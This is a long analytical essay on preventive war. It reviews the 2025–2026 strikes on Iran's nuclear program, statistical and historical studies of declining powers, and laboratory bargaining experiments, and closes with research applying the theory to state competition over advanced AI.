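Israel's leaders described Iran's nuclear work and missiles as a threat to their country's existence. But *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025) reports that Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, admitted on television on the first day of the war that force alone could not destroy the nuclear program. Iran reportedly kept highly enriched uranium at an underground site that the American bombs had not damaged. It then refused to let inspectors into the bombed facilities, so outsiders knew less about its program than before.

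Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program, but in February 2026 he said Iran had restarted it and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. American military intelligence thought Iran would need until 2035 to build such missiles. Around the time the next war began, the head of the IAEA said Iran had no "structured program" to build nuclear weapons, according to Global Security Review. His inspectors had not seen the bombed sites, so his statement did not prove that Iran had nothing to hide.

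On February 28, 2026, in the middle of negotiations with Iran, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other officials. American officials said they wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, destroy its missiles and navy, weaken its allies in the region, and bring down its government. The administration also spoke of taking Iran's oil and gas.

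Some officials called the war preemptive. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to attack and that Iran would have retaliated against American bases. This is a strange kind of preemption, because the expected Iranian attack depended on an ally striking first. Trump instead said that he thought Iran would attack and that he might have forced Israel's hand. Senator Mark Warner, who had been briefed before the war, said there was no evidence that Iran was going to strike the United States first.

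Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies around the Gulf and by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global fuel crisis. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had listed closing the strait as a possible response. A ceasefire in April and an agreement in June both broke down, and the conflict was still going on in early December. By November the Pentagon put its own spending at $48.3 billion. The war had killed thousands of people, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him.

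The attacks seriously damaged Iran's facilities, but the surviving uranium may have left Iran closer to a bomb than it would have been under the settlement being discussed in Geneva two days before the war. In April Trump said he did not care about the uranium because it was underground. The political scientists David Allison and Tyler Bowen think bombing, assassination and economic pressure often fail because the attacker has misread why the other state wants a nuclear program, according to the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire*. Their argument gives reason to doubt that further attacks will resolve the dispute over Iran's program.

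### Closing windows

These attacks may have been preventive wars by parties that feared decline, or stronger parties may have been taking advantage of Iran's weakness. The two explanations overlap, because a state that is unusually strong but expects its advantage to fade is also a declining party. Iran's ally Hezbollah had lost much of its strength by 2025. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* reports that Israel destroyed or disabled over 200 missile launchers during the June war and that Israeli aircraft could fly with little opposition.

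A rough calculation can separate Israel's fear that Iran would rebuild its defenses from its fear that Iran would build a bomb. Suppose Israel had an 80 percent chance of winning a war in June 2025. If it waited, that chance would fall to 60 percent once Iran had rebuilt its defenses, or to 30 percent if Iran had also built a bomb. If Israel put the chance of a bomb at 10 percent, waiting would lower its average chance of winning to 57 percent. Iran's rebuilt defenses would account for 20 points of that 23-point loss, and the bomb for 3. If the chance of a bomb were 50 percent, the loss would be 35 points, with 15 due to the bomb.

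The timing of Israel's 2025 attack suggests that opportunity mattered a great deal. Benjamin Netanyahu had made plans to attack Iran more than a decade earlier, so fear of an Iranian bomb can't by itself explain why he waited. By 2025 Iran had a larger stock of enriched uranium, which gave him a stronger nuclear motive, but Iran was also less able to hit back. Israel probably acted for both reasons, and the public record doesn't show which was decisive.

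The preventive explanation is weaker for the United States in 2026. The country was far stronger than Iran, and the threat to its own territory was years away. Iran's currency had collapsed in December, and its security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January. If the US government expected Iran to keep getting weaker, it had reason to wait, unless it hoped to overthrow the regime while it was vulnerable. Trump had publicly urged the protesters to take over.

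A nuclear-armed Iran would still have been harder to attack or coerce, so American leaders did have something to lose, but the loss may have been smaller than they assumed. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that found states with nuclear weapons were no more successful than others at forcing an opponent to give in.

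## What the statistics on all states show

Attacks on nuclear programs are too few to give more than a rough idea of how often declining parties strike first. Political scientists have also looked for preventive attacks in nearly two centuries of data on all states. Some studies measure how many wars had a preventive motive, and others measure how many expected declines led to war. Only the second figure is a base rate, and it can be tiny even when the first is high.

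The table shows this with invented numbers. Each observation is one pair of states in one year.

| | War | No war | Rate of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side expects to decline | 30 | 5,970 | 0.5% |
| Neither side expects to decline | 20 | 3,980 | 0.5% |

In this example, fear of decline had no effect on how often war broke out. War followed 0.5 percent of the expected declines and was just as common when nobody expected to decline. But one side feared decline in 30 of the 50 wars, or 60 percent, so a historian who studied only the wars could easily conclude that this fear was a leading cause.

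### Counting preventive wars

In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) examined 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. He used the same "revisionist" labels as Fogg and treated every other state as satisfied with the status quo. He reasoned that a satisfied state doesn't want a war, so if it attacks a revisionist one, it probably felt compelled to strike first.

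| Attacker | Target | Wars | Preventive or preemptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 2 | Probably |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Revisionist | Satisfied | 53 | No |

The 15 clearest cases make up 19 percent of the wars. Adding the eleven doubtful ones raises the share to 33 percent.

Lindley used the attackers' strength to decide how many of the doubtful wars to include. In the 15 clearest cases, attackers averaged 45 percent of the two sides' combined power on the composite index. Revisionists that attacked satisfied states averaged 70 percent. The average for the 11 doubtful wars works out at about 52 percent, which is roughly what eight wars at 45 percent and three at 70 percent would give. Lindley therefore counted eight of the 11 as preventive or preemptive, which brought his best estimate to 23 wars,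 or 29 percent.

This step assumes that weak attackers are the ones acting out of fear. Lindley reasonably thinks that a state that feels forced into war can't wait for a favorable moment. But Levy expects weak states to avoid preventive war because they would probably lose, and Copeland expects the attacker to have the strongest army. If Levy and Copeland are right, an attacker's weakness is evidence against a preventive motive.

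A more basic problem is that Lindley's rule includes no test of whether the attacker was declining. It counts Italy's invasion of Ottoman Libya in 1911, because the compilers label the Ottomans the revisionist side. It also counts the American war in Vietnam, which Lindley admits many analysts would hesitate to include. He left such cases unchanged because changing them by hand could look like manipulation, and he hoped errors in the two directions would roughly cancel out.

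The rule also leaves out the two attacks that scholars of decline cite most often. The First World War doesn't count because Austria-Hungary is both the revisionist and the attacker. Pearl Harbor has no entry of its own because the data list the Second World War as a single war that Germany began.

### How coding rules change the list

Lindley had two sources for who started each war. The Correlates of War data record the side that made the first attack in strength. The disputes data record the side that took the first military action, which can be only a threat or a show of force. The sources differ on 22 of the 79 wars, but Lindley thinks this matters little, because using the disputes data only raises the number of clear cases from 15 to 17.

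The two definitions give similar totals but count different sets of wars. Only nine wars in Lindley's appendix are clear cases under both. If the attacker is defined as the side that took the first military action, Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the Six-Day War of 1967 all drop out. The Falklands War and the Second World War are added, the Second World War because the disputes data list Poland as the side that acted first. With these changes, the count isn't a good measure of preventive or preemptive war, even if its total is about right.

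Lindley also reports that the share of wars that were clear cases rose from 15 percent in the nineteenth century to 30 percent after 1945. There were five clear cases in the earlier period and seven in the later one, so reclassifying two or three of them could remove most of the increase.

Lindley's data contain no information on whether an enemy attack was imminent, so he could not separate preventive wars from preemptive ones. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars and concluded that they almost never happen. He found three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War. If Reiter is right, either nearly all of Lindley's 23 wars were preventive or his rule is measuring something other than fear.

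Historians who read leaders' letters and minutes tend to find preventive motives more often than Lindley does. Levy thinks preventive reasoning is common in wars, and Copeland blames decline for all nine major wars he studied. These findings are compatible with Lindley's 29 percent because fear of decline can also influence a revisionist state, and Lindley always codes an attack by such a state on a satisfied one as "no" for preventive motives.

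### From wars to declines

Lindley warns that preventive wars can make up a large share of all wars and still be rare, because war itself is rare. By his figures, there were 15 to 23 preventive or preemptive wars in about 180 years.

To turn these into a base rate, we would need to know how many serious declines leaders expected. Fogg's data contain 572,424 yearly observations of pairs of states over nearly the same period. The next table assumes that all 23 of Lindley's wars were preventive and shows how the rate changes with the share of these observations in which one side expected a serious decline.

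| Share of observations with a serious expected decline | Number of observations | Rate of preventive war per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57,242 | 0.04% |
| 1% | 5,724 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 572 | 4% |

The same 23 wars are compatible with a serious yearly risk of 4 percent or a negligible one of 0.04 percent. A decline that lasted a decade would have about a 1 in 3 chance of ending in a preventive war at the higher rate, and about a 1 in 250 chance at the lower.

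Lemke (2003) pointed out in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* that nobody had yet made a general statistical study of how common the preventive motive was or whether it made war more likely. Using a measurable definition of the motive, he found that it was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

These two results are consistent with each other if the motive is also common in peacetime, as in the invented table above. They seriously weaken any argument based on a list of wars whose leaders feared decline, because many leaders who stayed at peace may have had the same fear.

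However, an average over all pairs of states could show no consistent effect even if the motive matters a great deal for a few pairs and not at all for the rest. The result also depends on whether the measure captures what leaders feared, such as a rival's new railway or a large arms purchase.

### Past shifts and expected shifts

Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson reached a different conclusion in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They argue that a proper test must measure what leaders expected, not only the power states have had so far. They built a statistical model to predict each state's future power and used it to estimate the state's future chance of winning a war against each possible opponent. The higher that expected chance was, the more likely that opponent was to start a war against the state.

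Measuring past shifts in power can give different results from measuring expected ones. One reason is that a state that has already been overtaken may have nothing left to prevent. If a rival's share of the two sides' power has climbed from 30 to 60 percent and is now stable, the past change is large but the expected change is zero. If the rival is still at 30 percent but is about to finish a large arms program, the past change is zero but the expected change is large.

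A successful preventive attack also stops the shift in power that prompted it. Suppose a rival's share of power would have risen from 40 to 60 percent, but its neighbor attacks and reduces it to 35 percent. The data will show only the fall from 40 to 35 percent, so the neighbor will appear to have attacked a weakening state. This is a problem for any test that uses later changes in power as a substitute for what leaders expected. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online teaching text, compares future shifts in the balance of power with the likelihood of a militarized dispute. If a test like this measures future shifts from later records, the fighting itself may have caused some of them.

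Bell and Johnson's forecasts avoid this problem as long as they rely only on information from before the war. But a statistical forecast can differ from what leaders believed. For example, a general model of national power would probably not include the Russian railway lines that worried German generals in 1914. Errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller than it is, so Bell and Johnson may have underestimated it.

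Fogg also found that war was more likely when the balance of power between two states was changing faster. This supports the idea that a rapidly closing window of opportunity is dangerous, but his measure of power includes military spending and personnel, which rise when states prepare for war. Some of the fast shifts may therefore have been preparations for wars that would have happened anyway. His result also doesn't show that the declining side attacked.

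Even a strong statistical effect can mean a small change in absolute risk. War began in 0.11 percent of all Fogg's observations, and in about 5 percent of those for the most relevant pairs, which are mostly powerful neighbors. Suppose that an expected shift in power doubled the risk, which is an invented figure:

| Pair of states | Yearly risk without the shift | Yearly risk with the shift | Ten-year risk without the shift | Ten-year risk with the shift |
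|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pair | 0.11% | 0.22% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Most relevant pairs | 5% | 10% | 40% | 65% |

Doubling the risk would matter far more for two powerful neighbors with a history of clashes than for two average states, where it would hardly matter to anyone planning for the next decade. Fogg counted any use of force as a war, so the absolute risks would be much lower if the table included only major wars.

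The declines that should be most dangerous are also scarce in the data. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare". If one in a thousand of Fogg's observations were such a shift, there would be about 572. We would expect 0.6 wars among them at the average rate of war, or 1.2 if the shifts doubled the risk. No statistical method could reliably distinguish 0.6 expected wars from 1.2. Large datasets therefore mostly provide evidence about small, slow changes in power, which should cause few wars according to the bargaining models.

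### Great powers that lost their rank

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent started with a list of declines instead of a list of wars. They found eighteen cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870, in which a great power fell at least one place in the ranking by economic output and stayed there for five years or more. These powers usually responded by cutting commitments and spending (retrenchment).

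*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the two political scientists' summary of their study for *International Security*, reports that the declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases (61 to 83 percent). War broke out near the change in rank in only one to four cases (6 to 22 percent). The ranges reflect cases that are hard to classify. Even fewer may have been preventive wars, since some could have had other causes or been started by another state.

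Eighteen cases are too few to estimate the rate of war precisely. One war in eighteen is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 27 percent, and four in eighteen with a rate from about 6 to 48 percent. If these cases are typical, though, the figures rule out the idea that a great power nearly always fights when a rival overtakes it.

MacDonald and Parent also found that declining great powers were 26 percent less likely than the others to start a dispute with another state, and less likely to escalate one. Over five years, their military personnel shrank by 0.8 percent on average, while those of the other great powers grew by 2.1 percent. Their military spending still grew, but by 2.2 percent compared with 8.4 percent for the others, which is a mild form of retrenchment. Great powers in steep decline also signed about twice as many alliance agreements as the average great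 power.

Great powers that fell faster retrenched more and avoided disputes more, which is the opposite of what theories of preventive war predict. This may be because they had less to fight with and needed to save money sooner. But MacDonald and Parent measured how states behaved around a loss of rank, whereas a leader deciding on a preventive attack expects a loss that is still some years away.

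They also argue that retrenchment works, since six of the fifteen states that retrenched regained their old rank, while none of the other three did. But if the six recoveries had fallen at random among the eighteen cases, there would be a 27 percent chance that none of those three recovered. The figures are therefore weak evidence that retrenching improves a declining state's chances of recovery, though a state that retrenched may have avoided a costly war.

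### What the ranking leaves out

MacDonald and Parent extended the argument in their 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, which has sixteen cases instead of eighteen. Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) notes that Britain is the declining power in six of the sixteen and Germany the rising power in eight. The results may therefore reflect how Britain handled its decline more than how declining powers behave in general. If, for example, four of the sixteen cases had led to war, none of them Britain's, the rate of war would be 25 percent with Britain included and 40 percent without it.

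The same review objects that losing first place is different from slipping from third to fifth. The leading state can set rules for the others, so it has more to lose and perhaps more reason to fight. The objection is good because most theories of power transition are about the leading state, but very few of the sixteen cases can involve that state.

In *Decline or Renewal?*, the historian Philip Zelikow (2019) agrees that retrenchment is common but criticizes the list of cases. He notes that it contains no American or Chinese declines, so it omits American worries in the 1970s, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution. It also omits Germany's fear of Russia before 1914, because Germany had not lost its economic rank.

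The last omission shows a bias in the method. A state enters the list only after a rival has overtaken it. If it attacks early and stops the rival's rise, no overtaking occurs and the count leaves out the preventive war. The rate of 6 to 22 percent could therefore be too low.

Zelikow would prefer a list of the times when a great power seriously debated its own decline and considered retrenchment, revival or preventive war. He argues that leaders' beliefs are what matter, and that economic output is a poor guide to them. Such a list would be more subjective, since historians would disagree about which debates were serious. It would also include the American debate about preventive war between 1949 and 1954.

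Zelikow expects that even a list three times as long would support MacDonald and Parent's main conclusion. This is plausible, but his own examples are mixed. After the Cultural Revolution, China retrenched and sought better relations with the United States. During and after the Great Leap Forward it became more aggressive, breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India.

He also suggests that a successful recovery can be more dangerous than a decline. After Japan defeated it in 1905, Russia scaled back its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy. By 1914 its ministers felt strong enough to stand firm in a Balkan crisis, and its recovery had also alarmed Germany. MacDonald and Parent date Russia's decline to 1903, so a count of wars near that date could include Japan's attack in 1904 but would not reflect how Russia's recovery contributed to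 the war of 1914.

### Attacks that rising states avoid

All these rates describe what happened after rising states had a chance to protect themselves. A state that fears a preventive attack can grow more slowly, accept limits on its weapons or offer concessions. If it does so and avoids a war, the case appears in the data as a peaceful shift in power, even if the declining side would otherwise have attacked.

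Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that the standard models neglect what a rising state can do before the shift takes place because they assume that it waits passively. In his models, gestures that merely cost money do not help. A public promise can help if the state's leaders would suffer politically for breaking it, and so can a step that limits how much power the state will gain. These measures work by reducing the commitment problem, not by revealing the state's secret intentions.

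The two-round bargaining model shows why a rising party can benefit from limiting its own growth. In the first example, the declining party's chance of winning was going to fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and it attacked. Suppose the rising party could permanently limit its growth so that the other side's chance fell only to 0.4. The declining party could then get 1.5 from the best possible peace, the same as from attacking, so it would have no reason to attack. The rising party would get 0.5, less than it hoped for but more than the 0.3 it would get on average from war.

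If ninety of a hundred rising parties in this position can limit their growth and ten cannot, declining parties attack only those ten, and the observed rate of attack is 10 percent. Yet all hundred declining parties were willing to attack a rival that grew without limits. The rate would be low because the motive was strong, since fear of an attack persuaded the other ninety to limit their growth.

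This kind of selection also distorts comparisons between large and small shifts. Rising states have the most freedom to grow when they know nobody will stop them, so some of the largest shifts will occur where an attack was never likely. A researcher could find that large shifts lead to attacks no more often than small ones, even if each declining state became more willing to attack as its expected loss grew.

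Fuerst tests his argument with three cases. After the Second World War, France feared a German recovery. West Germany reassured France between 1949 and 1955 by joining the European Coal and Steel Community and accepting limits on its rearmament, and France allowed it to rearm. Between 1933 and 1938, Germany saw that France was unwilling to attack, so it made what gains it could without trying to reassure France. In the years before 1956, domestic politics made Egypt's leaders unwilling to reassure Israel, and Israel attacked.

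The Egyptian case fits the argument best, because the rising state failed to offer reassurance and a preventive attack followed. The West German case is weaker evidence. American, British and French troops were stationed there, so a French preventive war was hardly realistic, and West Germany had other reasons to cooperate, such as regaining sovereignty. To show that fear of attack caused a state's restraint, a historian would need evidence of what the state would have done without that fear, such as leaders cutting back an arms program because they expected a rival to strike.

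The low rates can still be accurate despite selection. If the next rising party can restrain itself about as easily as earlier ones could, the observed rate is the right starting point for predicting how that shift in power will end. If the rising party can't, or if its rival can't check whether it has, the risk of an attack is probably higher than the observed rate.

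## Laboratory games in which one player will grow stronger

In a laboratory game, researchers decide how much power one player will lose and when, and they tell both players in advance. This avoids several problems with the historical record. Researchers don't have to guess what the declining side expected, the data include every round that ended peacefully, and the rising player can't slow its own growth to avoid an attack. Researchers can also create the commitment problem for only some players. *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* (Reed, Clark and colleagues, 2016) chose those players at random, so a difference in how the groups bargained would have to come from the commitment problem or from chance.

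### Twenty tokens in two stages

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 students in Nanjing play a game much like the two-round bargaining model. In each of two stages, a rising player offers a declining player some share of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens and ends the game, and the winner takes all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second. The rising player can't start a fight, so the declining player needn't worry about being attacked first.

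For the declining player, fighting in the first stage is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. Fighting in the second stage is worth 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 token, and it cancels whatever the player accepted earlier. Once the declining player has accepted at least 1 token, it has no reason to fight later, so the rising player can keep the whole second prize. The most the declining player can expect from peace is the first 10 tokens, which is less than the 11 it expects from fighting immediately, so it should attack in the first stage no matter what the rising player offers.

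The rising players mostly behaved as this reasoning predicts. They offered all 10 tokens in 54 percent of first stages, and when the game reached the second stage they offered an average of 0.47. But the declining players attacked in only 56.6 percent of rounds, when the reasoning predicts they would always attack. After an offer of all 10 tokens, they attacked 46.8 percent of the time and otherwise accepted a deal that was slightly worse than fighting.

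This wasn't necessarily a mistake. Accepting 10 tokens was safe and gave each player half of the total. Attacking carried an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 percent chance of losing 5. On average, attacking earned only one token more, worth about three American cents, so a mild dislike of risk or a preference for fairness would have outweighed the gain.

### Attacks that theory did not predict

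Abbink and colleagues ran six other versions of the game. In one, the declining player's first-stage chance of winning was 70 percent instead of 80, which lowered the value of attacking to 9 tokens and made peace possible in theory. Others changed the cost of fighting or how the players dealt with each other.

| Version | Average value of attacking | Does theory predict an attack? | Rate of attack | Rate after an offer of all 10 tokens |
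|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | Yes | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | No | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | Yes | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | No | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Binding promises | 11 | No | 44.3% | not comparable |
| Free messages | 11 | Yes | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same opponent every round | 11 | Yes | 37.4% | 32.5% |

In the two versions where theory predicts an attack and the players were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, they attacked in about 62 percent of rounds, compared with about 39 percent in the three versions where theory predicts peace. Attacks were more common where the theory predicts them, but the difference was far smaller than it should be if players always attacked in the first group and never in the second, as the theory predicts.

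Many of the attacks that the theory did not predict were reasonable responses to poor offers. In the version with the smaller shift, rising players had to offer at least 9 tokens to make peace worthwhile, and about half offered less. By a rough calculation from the published rates, nearly two-thirds of the attacks in this version followed offers below 9. The theory failed there mainly because rising players offered too little. The attacks after an offer of all 10 tokens are harder to explain, because the declining player gave up a guaranteed 10 for a gamble worth 9.

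The cost of fighting had the largest effect. When it was 9 tokens, attacks almost disappeared in the later rounds, as the rising players learned to offer all 10 tokens. An offer of 7 should have satisfied the declining players, but they often fought unless they got all 10. Abbink and colleagues suggest that the declining players were willing to pay to teach the rising players a lesson.

### Promises and conversation

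In the basic game, each rising player announced a plan for the second stage but was free to break it. These plans had no measurable effect on the rate of attack, as the bargaining models predict for promises that nobody can enforce.

In the version with binding promises, the computer carried out the plan. The rising player could avoid an attack by offering at least 11 tokens in total over the two stages, which would leave it with up to 9 instead of losing an average of 1. The rate of attack fell, but only to 44.3 percent. Rising players offered less than 11 tokens in 42 percent of rounds, and declining players attacked in about 60 percent of those rounds. When the offer was at least 11 tokens, they still attacked 32 percent of the time.

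An enforceable agreement makes peace possible, but the two sides still have to agree on its terms. When rising players could bind themselves, some offered too little and others more than they had to, so they earned an average of 3.6 tokens per round, compared with 3.7 in the basic game. The declining players' earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8.

Letting the players talk was more effective. When they could send each other free messages for two minutes before each round, the rate of attack fell to 28.9 percent, about half the rate in the basic game. Their messages show that they often agreed on one of two equal divisions: 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. The 5-token division requires trust, because the rising player is free to offer nothing in the second stage. Yet declining players attacked after only 31 percent of 5-token offers, compared with 66 percent in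 the basic game.

Abbink and colleagues doubt that trust in the rising player's announced plan explains this, since the plans still had no measurable effect. But a declining player who accepts 5 tokens and expects nothing more gives up an average of 6. At least some players probably believed the messages, even if a number typed into a form did not persuade them.

This result challenges the view that better communication can't solve a commitment problem. It is less encouraging for states, because they can nearly always talk to each other already. Japan and the United States, for example, negotiated for months in 1941. The version of the game with messages is therefore the closer comparison, and declining players still attacked in more than a quarter of its rounds.

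### How a longer future can encourage an attack

Players who faced the same opponent for all 20 rounds attacked less often than those who met a new one each round. This fits the well-known finding from other games that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, found the opposite in a game based on Fearon's model with infinitely many rounds.

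In Tingley's game, the players divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining player's chance of winning a fight falls from 70 to 30 percent after the first period and stays there. A fight costs each player 0.2, and the winner keeps the entire prize for as long as the game lasts. The chance that the game continued after each period was 30 percent for one group of 36 students and 70 percent for another.

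Fearon's condition for an attack, δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)², gives opposite predictions for the two groups, which differ in δ, the chance of continuing. If δ is 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so the declining player should reject any offer. If δ is 0.3, the left side is −0.09 and the right side is 0.098, so a deal exists, and the rising player should offer 0.73 of the first prize. Each student played all 11 others in the session, then played them all again.

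| Offers in the first period | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first cycle | 55% attacked | 54% attacked |
| All offers, second cycle | 51% attacked | 63% attacked |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first cycle | 24% attacked | 43% attacked |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second cycle | 35% attacked | 61% attacked |

The longer future made attacks much more common when offers were generous. Across all offers, attack rates did not differ in the first cycle, and the 12-point gap in the second could still be due to chance (p = 0.08). Low offers again explain part of this, since the average offer in the short-future group, where peace was possible, was only 0.56 in the first cycle and 0.63 in the second.

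The two findings on repetition are compatible because the players faced different futures. In Nanjing, students who kept the same opponent started every round with the original balance of power, so a declining player who attacked would soon need that opponent's cooperation again. An attack in one round made an attack in the next about 37 percentage points more likely. In Tingley's game, the declining player would be weak in every future period, and an attack ended the bargaining permanently. Most power shifts between states are closer to Tingley's game, since a state that loses its lead doesn't quickly regain it.

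### Fighting without a decline

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found that a long future can lead to fighting even when neither player is declining. They paired 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to compete for a prize of 100 points per round. Each player spent 30 points on arms, then chose to split the prize or fight. If both chose to split, each kept 20 points per round for as long as the game lasted. If either chose to fight, 30 points of that round's prize were destroyed and a random draw decided the winner, who got the full 100 points in every later round and no longer had to buy arms.

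| Chance of another round | Average payoff from splitting | Average payoff from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players responded to whether fighting was advantageous, but hardly to the size of the advantage. Between the last two rows, the advantage of fighting rose from 15 points to 75, but the share of players who chose to fight rose by only 3 percentage points.

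When there was no second round, fighting was a clear mistake, and only 27 percent of players chose it. But either player could start a fight, so about half of the pairs ended up in one. The Nanjing game and Tingley's game allow only the declining player to attack, so they leave out this source of risk.

This experiment also shows that decline need not be the reason people fight when the future matters. The players had equal strength throughout, and they fought to get rid of a rival and the yearly cost of arming against it. Eisenhower worried about a similar cost in 1953, but the Soviet arsenal was also growing, and the historical record can't easily separate the two motives.

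### Emotion and thinking ahead

Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, suggest that strong emotion can make a preventive attack less likely, although such attacks are often seen as a product of fear. They measured players' emotional arousal through changes in their skin's electrical conductivity. Players rejected offers when they expected their opponent to grow stronger, but arousal interfered with the reasoning that leads to an attack. To see the danger in a generous offer, a player has to work out what the opponent will do once stronger and then reason back to the present.

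Skin conductance measures how strongly people react but can't distinguish fear from anger or excitement. The result also concerns decisions made within minutes, whereas Germany's generals had years to develop their argument for an early war, which rested partly on calm reasoning about Russian railways. In a follow-up experiment, Renshon and colleagues imitated the institutions that are supposed to solve commitment problems and found that these helped, which agrees with the Nanjing result on binding promises.

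### Students and states

The experiments are good evidence that an expected loss of power can by itself make people attack. In Nanjing, the basic game and the version with the smaller shift differed only in the declining player's first-stage chance of winning, and that changed the rate of attack by about 16 percentage points. This supports Bell and Johnson's finding that expected shifts make war more likely. It also suggests that Lemke's failure to find a consistent effect may be due more to how he measured the motive, or to the other options states have, than to the absence of such a motive.

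The laboratory rates are too high to use as base rates for states. The lowest rate in Nanjing was about 27 percent, while war broke out in 6 to 22 percent of MacDonald and Parent's cases of great-power decline. One likely reason is that every declining player in these games faces a large, sudden loss of power, which few states do. The declining player also can't find an ally, buy weapons or wait to see whether the forecast was wrong.

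The evidence on whether the prospect of heavy losses deters attacks is mixed. It nearly eliminated attacks in the laboratory and probably restrained the United States in the early 1950s. But Fuhrmann and Kreps found no evidence that likely retaliation deters attacks on nuclear programs, and Japan attacked in 1941 even though it was very unlikely to win. Unlike the students in the experiments, leaders have to estimate how much they will lose by fighting, and the American government's estimate for Iraq was far too low.

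Small stakes are an obvious limitation, though perhaps not the most serious one. The bargaining models depend on the relative sizes of the payoffs, which an experiment can reproduce with small sums. But people may become more cautious when they could lose a city instead of a few dollars, and nobody can test that. The students also decided alone, without having to persuade voters or overrule an army, which Japan's prime minister failed to do.

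Experience could matter as much as the stakes. Tingley's students behaved more as the theory predicts after they had played many times, and Tingley suspects that officials who are used to shifting power would do so sooner. But few leaders face more than one decision about preventive war, so they may most resemble students in the first cycle, who attacked about equally often whether or not the theory predicted an attack.

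## Using the record to judge rivals and partners in AI

Since 2025, researchers have applied the theory of preventive war to states that compete over advanced AI. Most write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance on a wide range of tasks. A state is a declining party if it expects a rival to get AGI first and expects AGI to bring a great deal of power.

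In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which this kind of decline could lead to an attack. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

The paper's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same findings. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables behind them: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well the ways of stopping it would work, what those would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Levy's 1987 list of what makes decline dangerous is similar. The risk of preventive attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and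 decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

One plausible reason for the finding about monopolies is that a state with AGI may have better weapons and knows that the technology works. A state that is behind would have to risk war based on a forecast. But the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it. Israel did attack to protect its nuclear monopoly in the Middle East, but its opponents were much weaker.

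The record of nuclear programs also supports a low estimate of the chance of open war over AI. Attacks on these programs outside an existing war were rare, and none of the targets had a bomb to retaliate with. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons.

Forecasters disagree widely about how fast power would shift. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a prediction of a century's technological progress in a decade, as well as sceptics who expect procurement and production to slow the shift.

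### What AI could change between nuclear powers

James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies much of this theory, doubts that AGI would greatly shift power between nuclear states. He explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on how its army and economy compared with its enemies'. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, but its bombs make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon thinks an economic boom driven by AGI would not change this. To escape the threat of retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy the enemy's entire arsenal in one strike or stop nearly every bomb from reaching it.

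Fearon thinks both would be extremely hard. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. Even against a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country. Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

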